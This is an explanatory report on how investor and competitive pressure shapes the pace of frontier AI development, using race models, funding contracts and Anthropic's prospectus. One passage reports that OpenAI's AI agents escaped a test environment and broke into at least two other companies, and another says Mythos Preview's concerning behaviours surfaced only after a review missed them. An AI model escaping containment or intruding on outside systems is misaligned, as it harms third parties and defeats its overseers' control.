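# Market and investor pressure on the pace of AI development, and what outsiders can do to limit it

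## How AI companies are funded, and who outside them can set limits

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Outside China, the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Each developer decides when to begin training a model, how long to test it, when to let its own staff use it and when to sell it. Investors, customers and rivals tend to push developers to move through these steps faster.

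Observers disagree about whether that reward leads developers to take risks they would otherwise avoid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, concluded that the rate of development can press companies to put speed ahead of managing risk. Dario Amodei (2026), who is himself a participant as Anthropic's chief executive, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". In such a race, the reward for being first is so large that each company gains by moving faster than it would choose to if it were alone. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, holds that a slowdown would let Chinese developers catch up. When the heads of leading developers endorsed slower development in September 2026, he said that if they did not act on it, they would reveal a bid for "regulatory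 capture", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

### From training to release

Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview in the months before April 2026, following the usual stages. The first is pretraining, a costly stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A developer can shorten pretraining by using more chips, or delay it to strengthen its own security first.

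Next, in post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers. They usually alternate between refining and testing until the results satisfy them, but a hurried company can settle for fewer rounds. The system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks) for Anthropic's Mythos Preview describes tests on versions from several points in training, including one without any safeguards, and further tests by outside groups, including government organisations. In it, Anthropic also admits that it discovered oversights late in the process that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do.

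Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, often begins well before the public hears of the model. Early signs of strong capabilities in Mythos Preview worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour alignment review, its first, before giving staff wide access to an early version. The review checked whether the model behaved as its makers intended. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February. But the review missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only later, in monitored use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A longer review might not have caught them, because the long tasks on live networks that worried the company were hard to reproduce in a test.

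A company can limit a release without withholding the model entirely. According to the chronology in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic disclosed the model on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. It gave access only to a small number of partners for defensive security work, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company tuned the safeguards conservatively to release "both safely and quickly", and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The company saved time by releasing a slightly worse product and leaving the finer tuning for later.

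### Four meanings of "moving fast"

Public debate about AI often confuses several kinds of speed. Strictly, the pace of AI is how fast capabilities grow, such as how much more the best models can do after six months, whether or not anyone outside the company has seen them.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 69 days after Fable 5.1. The dates for 5.1 and 5.2 are those of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The shorter gap does not prove that capabilities grew faster, since a company can split the same progress into more releases.

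Testing time is how long the developer and outsiders examine a model before a decision that depends on the results. If training overruns and the release date doesn't move, testing time can shrink. The start of internal use matters because staff who write code and run experiments with a new model may build its successor sooner. This feedback, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, is called recursive self-improvement.

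On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and paused model launches (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It continued its research, but said it would wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on the capabilities of later models. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

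Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours an outright pause in AI research, put the effect much lower. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he estimated that the pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress, would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These figures come from the group's own model, and Lifland thinks the first is a little too low. The two men are not really contradicting each other, because a six-week delay in training sets back capabilities by much less than six weeks if researchers spend that time finding improvements for the delayed run to use.

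### Where the money comes from

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI researchers can draw on the profits of large advertising businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent company and must raise money from investors before their revenue covers their costs.

For years, AI companies raised money mainly through venture rounds, which are private sales of new shares at a negotiated valuation. These rounds are now much larger than the word "venture" suggests. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion in new investment in February 2026, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, at a valuation of $965 billion including the new money.

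Much of this capital comes from companies that also sell to the developers. OpenAI's February investors were the Japanese group SoftBank, the chip designer Nvidia and Amazon, which runs the largest cloud computing business. The Republic reported that Amazon promised $50 billion, with $15 billion first and the other $35 billion dependent on preset conditions. The two companies also expanded a computing agreement from $38 billion to as much as $100 billion over eight years, according to People Matters. OpenAI may therefore pay Amazon up to twice what Amazon invests in it. An investor that is also a supplier gains both when the developer's shares rise and when the developer uses more computing.

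Suppliers also lend to AI companies. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contracts attached to Anthropic's stock market filing. The chip company Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later, in place of rent on its equipment. The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a Breach Period. Interest is added to the debt every quarter, so at the 9% rate, $1 billion of notes grows to about $1.093 billion in a year. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which are blacked out in the public copy of the contract.

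Companies that supply AI developers also take on debt. Oracle, which is building data centres for OpenAI, sold shares and bonds in November 2026 to finance the work, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). The bondholders have no contract with OpenAI, but they have a stake in its ability to pay Oracle.

A compute commitment is a contract to pay for computing capacity in future years, and the developer owes most of the money regardless of its revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) compares Anthropic's commitments, as much as $750 billion in the October filing, with its sales. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay based on usage, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told prospective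 shareholders that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

The newest source of funding is the public share sale. Anthropic (2026) reported that its offering in November raised about $93.5 billion, with a further $26 billion from seven suppliers, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which bought shares privately at the same price. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the suppliers' shares carry almost no votes. Any influence the suppliers have therefore comes mainly through their contracts. The same filing describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) noted that SpaceX, whose chief executive Elon Musk also heads SpaceXAI,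 had raised $75 billion in June. OpenAI put off its own sale. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. This is OpenAI's own explanation, but it suggests that Altman expects public shareholders to get in the way of that work.

Investors want their shares to gain value, which at these valuations takes years of rapid growth. Customers want the most useful model for the price and can switch when a rival offers a better one. Lenders want interest and principal paid on time, and gain little from growth beyond what the company needs to repay them.

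None of them needs to ask for less testing, because the pressure can come from competition. A developer that falls a few months behind may lose customers, and without their payments it cannot meet its commitments. OpenAI made a similar point to its investors in February, in a statement quoted by American Bazaar, when it said that leadership would go to whoever could expand infrastructure fast enough to meet demand. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a force in the other direction. He says that recruits often choose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, and that the companies they turn down then take more interest in that practice, though he offers no figures.

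### Who outside the industry can act

A non-industry actor is anyone outside the developers, their suppliers and their investors who tries to influence them. These actors hold quite different levers.

| Actor | Lever | How it reaches a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Legislatures and government agencies | Enforceable rules | They can require tests, block a release, restrict exports or impose fines |
| Courts and the people who sue | Damages and court orders | A judgment makes the developer pay for harm or change a practice; insurers may pass the expected cost on in premiums |
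| Independent researchers and evaluators | Information | They find out what a model does, or how well a company tests it, and tell others |
| Journalists and campaigners | Reputation | They make a practice costly with customers, recruits and politicians |
| Employees | Labour | They can refuse work, resign, speak out or choose another employer |
| Voters | Votes | They change who writes the rules and what legislators think is worth their time |

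Several of these levers work only if they lead someone else to act. Voters cannot give developers orders, but they can influence legislators. Berkowitz described legislators who discovered, 51 days before the November 2026 elections, that cracking down on AI could win them support. Similarly, a researcher's finding changes little until an agency, a court or a customer acts on it.

Employees are a borderline case because they work for the companies they are trying to influence. "Pacing the Frontier", a petition signed by more than 1,200 staff at leading developers, urged the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. It said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios reported that Altman then said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so the petition is partly company lobbying and weaker evidence of pressure from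 employees.

A similar doubt applies to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. Unless a law guarantees that access, the developer can withdraw it. Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators.

### Voluntary commitments and binding limits

A voluntary commitment is a promise by a developer that no court or agency can enforce as such, whereas a binding limit is one that a government or court can enforce against the developer. The two differ in who decides whether a breach has occurred and in what happens after one.

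Most safety practice is still voluntary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing risks from their most capable models in 2025, while only a few legal regimes had begun to require such practices. Anthropic calls its own Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework". In February 2026 it rewrote the policy on its own authority, dropping the rule that it must decide which "AI Safety Level" of protections each model needs and making its overall risk assessments more demanding. The company also notes that the policy did not require it to keep Mythos Preview from general sale, so that decision rested on its own judgement at the time, which it remained free to change.

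Amodei now proposes a stronger rule for the whole industry. In passages that Lifland quotes, he argues that government should be able to block a model's training, internal use or commercial release when the model presents an unacceptable risk to the public. Such a rule would cover training and internal use, which outsiders rarely see.

An enforceable law may change nothing if the fine is small, and a promise can cost a company real money even if no one can enforce it. But some of the developers' obligations are easier to enforce than others. Suppliers can enforce their contracts if Anthropic fails to pay for computing it has ordered, while skipping the 14-day wait would break no contract, though Anthropic could face legal trouble if it misled shareholders about the wait.

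A developer may slow down for reasons other than outside limits, so a slowdown alone doesn't show that a limit worked. OpenAI paused model training in July 2026 after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two other companies, according to Axios. Altman's alarm at the accident may be enough to explain the pause, without any pressure from regulators or the public. Similarly, a company may hurry to satisfy investors or because its managers think the product is ready. The evidence therefore has to show whether commercial pressure changes what developers do, and whether outside limits reverse that change.

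## What formal models say about competition between speed and safety

Economists and philosophers have used formal models to study how competition could lead companies to take risks that each would avoid if it were alone. The models describe a few firms, what each can choose, and what each stands to gain or lose. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm would gain by changing only its own. The results show which assumptions a dangerous race depends on, so readers can check those assumptions against the facts, but they cannot measure the pressure on real developers.

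### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so if the winner chose 0.7, the race has a 30% chance of ending in disaster.

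A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, it values that outcome at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much capability matters to winning. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting precautions.

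Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gains e from being the one that built it. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ. Lowering safety also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own lack of safety.

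Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With maximum enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The danger rises as teams know more about their capabilities, because they can adjust how much risk they take. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to compensate, which a strong team has less need to do. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only as many precautions as it can without losing its lead, which is very few if the runner-up is close behind.

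Both results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, extra teams make the race safer, because a weak team can win only if all its rivals are weaker. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. When enmity and μ are both low, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. The model is therefore a poor argument for secrecy in general, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can undermine the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

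### More firms, more resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) focuses on the teams' budgets rather than their skill. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In the model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes catastrophe less likely but delays AGI's arrival. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, the model assumes that firms believe being first is enormously valuable and that AGI could end in a catastrophe that hits everyone.

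In the economists' model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms leads each firm to spend a larger share of its budget on speed to keep up with the others. Since the pool has not grown, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. AGI then arrives sooner, with a higher chance of catastrophe.

In a model by Dziuda and her co-authors, the expected value of achieving AGI turns negative once the number of firms passes a critical point, but the firms keep racing. A firm that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Dziuda and her co-authors think this could be why some executives warn of disaster and ask for regulation while investing billions. A rule that slowed every firm would suit these executives, even though they wouldn't benefit from slowing down alone.

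The effect of extra resources also depends on the critical number of firms. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms, because they can do more safety work while also moving faster, but it raises the risk when there are many. A cap on computing power could therefore raise the risk in an industry of two or three developers and lower it in a crowded one. This result is hard to apply because nobody knows whether the present industry is above or below the critical number.

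Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues tested four policies: consolidating the industry, regulating resources, giving firms ways to commit themselves, and adding a cautious public developer. Each improves welfare only in some conditions. Dziuda suggests combining them by limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A public project that put safety ahead of speed could also lead private firms to be more careful.

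### A worked example

The following illustration is simpler than either model, and its numbers are not estimates of real risk. Each of n firms spends a share x of its resources on speed and the rest on safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the total speed. The winner's system fails with probability x, the share the winner spent on speed. The winner gains 1 if its system is safe, and every firm loses D if it fails.

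Consider one firm that chooses x while each of its n − 1 rivals chooses y. Total speed is S = x + (n − 1)y, and the firm's expected payoff is

U = [x(1 − x) − D(x² + (n − 1)y²)] / S

The part with x(1 − x) is the firm's chance of winning multiplied by the chance that its system is safe. The part with D is the expected cost of a failure, whichever firm wins. The firm does best where a small change in x makes no difference to U. Setting the derivative to zero gives

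(1 − 2x − 2Dx)S = x(1 − x) − D(x² + (n − 1)y²)

The firms are identical, so in equilibrium they all choose the same share. Putting y = x and S = nx into the equation and dividing by x leaves n(1 − 2x − 2Dx) = 1 − x − nDx, and therefore

x = (n − 1) / (2n − 1 + nD)

If firms lose nothing from a failure except the prize (D = 0), two firms each spend a third of their resources on speed, and five firms each spend four ninths. This share, x, is also the winner's chance of failure, so the race ends in failure 33% of the time with two firms and 44% with five. If every firm loses as much from a failure as the winner would gain from a safe win (D = 1), the figures fall to 20% and 29%.

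All of this risk comes from competition. If the firms could agree on a common x, they would choose a value close to zero, since each would win just as often and almost nothing would fail. The illustration leaves out any disadvantage of waiting, which would raise the agreed value. With D = 0, each of two firms could then expect nearly 1/2, compared with 1/3 when they race.

An example with five firms and D = 1 illustrates Dziuda's point. Each firm expects to earn 1/7 from safe wins and lose 2/7 from failures, so it would have been better off if the race had never begun. But if it quit while the other four carried on as before, it would still lose the 2/7 and would also give up the 1/7.

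### Does the first firm take most of the prize?

Firms have less reason to hurry when losing is not so bad. If each loser in the illustration gets half as much as the winner after a safe win, then with D = 0, failure risk drops from 33% to 20% for two firms and from 44% to 29% for five. Because losers now have a stake in the winner's success, all the firms are as careful as a failure cost of D = 1 would make them.

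Real markets do not always favour the first company to enter. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, list advantages on both sides. The first company can secure scarce hardware, data and researchers, and make it hard for users to leave. A later one can build on the first company's research and wait until the market and the regulations are clearer. They admit that a first-mover advantage in AI may be weak or absent, in which case companies have less reason to cut corners on safety.

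Askell and colleagues also question whether the race has an end. AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race, trying to stay ahead of one another with each new system. This seems more natural than a single decisive victory, since customers can switch so freely. A perpetual race still rewards speed, especially when the leaders are close, but a company that loses one round can win the next, unless a sudden leap in capabilities puts the leader years ahead. They call the case for such a leap speculative, though recursive self-improvement might produce one.

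*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lets the value of a lead vary. In its model, three developers race through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. When they race, the developers get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be 6%.

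Halving the effect of a head start on the odds lengthens the race to 29 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 49%, so the results depend heavily on how much being early is worth. Gan assumed that the three developers spend half of their computing power on research and chose the value of being early that produces this share, rather than measuring that value from sales or profits.

He also worked out that if every developer published its findings about capabilities immediately, the three would slow to the pace of the common rule, because research would no longer give any of them a lead. Actual open releases come late and leave much out, and foreign rivals can read them too.

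### Does safety cost speed?

Testing and safety research take time and money that a company could spend on making its models more capable. Pharmaceutical companies face a similar tradeoff and also gain from being early to market, but they have not raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make established industries pay for more of their failures. They expected those forces to be weaker in AI, because buyers can't easily tell how safe a complex model is, and its developer may not know either.

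Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how far losses to an AI developer's business customers encourage safety. One developer supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency bears the loss. Competition leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The developer also gains from safety, even if accidents don't harm its reputation, because it can charge more for a safer model. But the fee doesn't capture the full benefit of safety, so the developer may invest too little. Tsoy models only everyday errors, not catastrophic risks.

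Amodei argues that responsible practices can spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". A company adopts such a practice, recruits and customers reward it, and rivals copy the practice to avoid losing those recruits and customers. If he is right, safety can improve a company's competitive position, and a company would have a reason to prevent harm to others even if it never had to pay for that harm.

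His evidence is mainly his experience of hiring. He says that once a few recruits have cited a practice, rivals take more interest in it "almost without fail", and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This is the recollection of an interested party, and he does not name the practices. Rivals may also take an interest in a practice without adopting it. And recruits can reward only what they know about, which gives a company little reason to spend longer on a test that nobody outside will hear of. Customers in Tsoy's model likewise pay to avoid errors they notice, and rare catastrophes are hard to notice in advance.

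Amodei himself acknowledges that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

The illustration can include such rewards by making a firm's chance of winning depend on x(1 − x), speed multiplied by safety, instead of on speed alone. With D = 0, the equilibrium speed becomes (n − 1)/(3n − 2), so failure risk falls from 33% to 25% for two firms and from 44% to 31% for five. A race to the top of this strength weakens the race to the bottom but doesn't stop it.

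Developers may also respond to safer methods by going faster. In Gan's model, raising every developer's safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, partly because developers increase their capability research from 50% to 75%. If a common rule also covers capability research, the probability falls to 4%.

### Do firms ignore harm to others?

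In all of these models, a firm that causes a disaster loses at least its own prize. The firm doesn't take into account the damage to everyone else. Askell and colleagues treat this as a deliberate simplification, since real companies have leaders and staff who care about the consequences. They warn that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can help to make them so.

Gan estimated how much this neglect matters compared with rivalry for the prize. In his model, each of three developers counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. When the probability of catastrophe is 75%, rivalry accounts for about 65% of the gap between racing and a common rule, and neglect of the others' losses accounts for the rest. When the probability is 25%, rivalry accounts for 44%. The split depends on which factor he removes first, so these figures are averages over both orders. Making developers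 pay for harm would therefore do relatively more good if the danger is moderate than if it is extreme.

A larger shared loss does not necessarily deter anyone. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the cost of a catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when a player decides when to deploy, so its size does not affect the timing. In the illustration, D does not cancel because a firm that slows down also makes failure less likely.

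The risk of failure also depends on which firms bear its cost. If only the firm whose system fails bears the cost D, the equilibrium risk is (n − 1)/((2n − 1)(1 + D)). With D = 1, that is 17% for two firms and 22% for five, compared with 20% and 29% when every firm bears the same cost. Firms have more reason to be careful when they bear only the cost of their own failures, because being careful can't protect them from a rival's. Legal damages resemble a cost that falls only on the firm at fault, provided that courts award them.

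### Can firms bind themselves?

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Two developers each choose to be careful or to hurry, and both would rather be careful together than hurry together. But each does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry. Abraham, Kavner and Moon describe the race this way in the title of their RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this description, arguing that people overestimate the rewards of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

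The main alternative is a stag hunt, in which a developer prefers to be careful as long as it expects the other to be careful, and hurries only out of distrust. Assurance can solve a stag hunt, while a prisoner's dilemma requires someone to change the rewards. Askell and colleagues add that a prisoner's dilemma becomes more like a stag hunt when the same players meet repeatedly, since a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. They argue that cooperation is easier when trust is high, when the shared gain from caution and the shared loss from haste are large, and when a company gains little by cheating and loses little if others cheat.

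Two chief executives have described their own position as something like a stag hunt. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. An executive gives up nothing by making such statements, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what makes such an agreement hard to reach.

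*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that each decide when to stop development for good. If the danger is high enough relative to the profit from going on, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. When each firm immediately sees that the other has stopped, the race always ends at or before a certain level of technology. When firms are slow to learn that the other has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

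*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model by the same economists, in which firms can slow down and start again. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the most advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the hazard is low, the firms race. If it is intermediate, they may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium, and two firms that care only about profit can pace themselves without government intervention.

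This result depends on whether each firm can see what the other is doing. If capabilities stay hidden for a while before deployment, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Such delays are normal in this industry, and Mythos Preview's lasted six weeks. An embedded evaluator who reported a developer's progress to its rivals, or to a body they all trusted, would shorten the time that progress stays hidden.

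A firm might also slow down alone and hope that others follow. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible promise to do so can benefit the firm, because rivals respond by slowing down too. In the illustration, only small promises benefit the firm. With two firms and D = 0, if one firm binds itself to spend 28% on speed instead of 33%, its rival slows to 32%, and its own expected payoff rises very slightly, from 0.333 to 0.337. Failure risk falls only to 30%. If the firm bound itself to 10%, failure risk would fall to 19%, but the firm would lose almost a fifth of its expected payoff. A company can therefore profit from a modest pledge and advertise it sincerely, but a pledge large enough to reduce risk substantially would leave it worse off.

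Gan reaches a similar result in a model with three developers. If one developer cuts its research to the level that a common rule would set for all three, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of computing power to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that would result if all three followed the rule. If the prize were somewhat smaller, the other two would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

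### When a rule helps and when it harms

If firms can't bind themselves, a government might do it for them. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) examined when this would help. In their model, developers that skip precautions work s times as fast as careful ones, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Over time, developers imitate whichever approach earns more.

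In a race where the final prize is close and much larger than any earnings along the way, developers that all skip precautions finish s times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p. They would do better if all of them were careful whenever s(1 − p) < 1, or equivalently p > 1 − 1/s.

Caution must meet a stricter condition to spread by imitation. A careless developer takes the whole prize from a careful one, while two developers of the same kind each get half. If each developer meets both kinds equally often, a careless one earns three times as much as a careful one, before accounting for speed (s) and the risk of a setback (p). Caution therefore spreads only when 3s(1 − p) < 1, or equivalently when p > 1 − 1/(3s).

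If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, developers take precautions without regulation when the risk of a setback is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off if everyone took precautions, but competition drives them to skip them, so regulation helps. Below 33%, they are all better off skipping precautions, and regulation only delays useful products. When the prize will take a long time to reach, careful developers tend to prevail, and society would sometimes gain if they took more risks.

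The case against regulation at low risk depends on Han and colleagues' choice to measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. Their conclusions hold when a setback also hurts the other developers, but not necessarily when it hurts people outside the race. Including that harm would lower the 33% threshold and widen the range in which regulation helps.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, proposed a way to avoid punishing useful risks. Developers choose whether to sign a safety agreement, and only those that sign and then break it face a penalty, from their peers or from an institution. This led to socially beneficial outcomes in every short race the modellers considered, whereas penalties for all risk-taking sometimes did harm. Most of the safety promises that developers make today are not binding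 in this way.

### From a possible mechanism to its strength

A model can show that a mechanism is coherent, in this case that firms can race towards disaster even when they dislike it, understand the danger and make no mistakes. The size of the effect depends on numbers that the modeller puts in, so the model doesn't establish how strong the mechanism is in any real industry.

Gan's headline figures depend heavily on those inputs. He takes the 75% probability of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that favours a pause. If the probability at full speed is below about 12%, the model cannot reproduce the racing he assumes, whatever the value of the prize for being early. In surveys he cites, AI researchers' median estimate is 5 to 10%, although he argues that the probability would be higher for a very fast takeoff.

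Models disagree about whether additional competitors increase or reduce risk. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, modelled players whose activity threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, the danger arises once there are two competitors, but each additional one makes them less reckless. Polborn is also one of the three economists behind the Chicago model, in which additional firms make competitors more reckless. A regulator deciding whether to block a merger between two AI developers could find support for either decision.

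Experiments can test whether people behave as the models assume. In one game, played by both people and language models, a player who develops safely moves one step per round and pays a cost. An unsafe player moves one and a half steps but builds up a risk of a setback, which can happen only if that player wins. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind drove human players to develop unsafely. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models used more extreme and less varied strategies than people did.

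The link between falling behind and taking risks is what a race model would predict. But the experimenters fixed the size of the prize and the extra speed from skipping precautions. Both quantities are disputed for real developers, and contracts, accounts and share prices are better evidence of them.

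## What company accounts and share prices show about pressure to move fast

Anthropic publishes the most useful accounts of any frontier developer, because it is the first AI-only company to list its shares. In October 2026 it issued a prospectus, the description of finances, contracts and risks that a company must publish before selling shares to the public in the United States. It added its third-quarter results on 2 November. The prospectus shows in unusual detail how money puts pressure on a developer, but it covers only one company, and during a boom.

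*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in that quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. But quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, and its spending commitments reached about $895 billion, mostly for computing.

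Anthropic's operating loss includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, the company would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. It blames the loss mainly on short-term computing agreements, which MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts at $5 billion. Anthropic says that computing bought this way "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts. Developers therefore risk paying more later if they order too little in advance, or paying for machines they don't need if they order too much.

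### Computing bought years ahead

Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, describes the terms of the largest contracts for cloud computing:

| Supplier | Commitment | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
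| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only after such a breach, or for capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of about $269 billion, regardless of how much computing it uses. Its contracts with SpaceXAI, a rival developer, are more flexible. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, but either company can cancel the contracts on the same notice. SpaceXAI could therefore take away part of Anthropic's computing within months.

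Of the $895 billion, $69.8 billion falls due by the end of September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to MarketWatch. The rest falls due by 2045. Anthropic can easily pay the first $69.8 billion. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and it has since raised more by selling shares.

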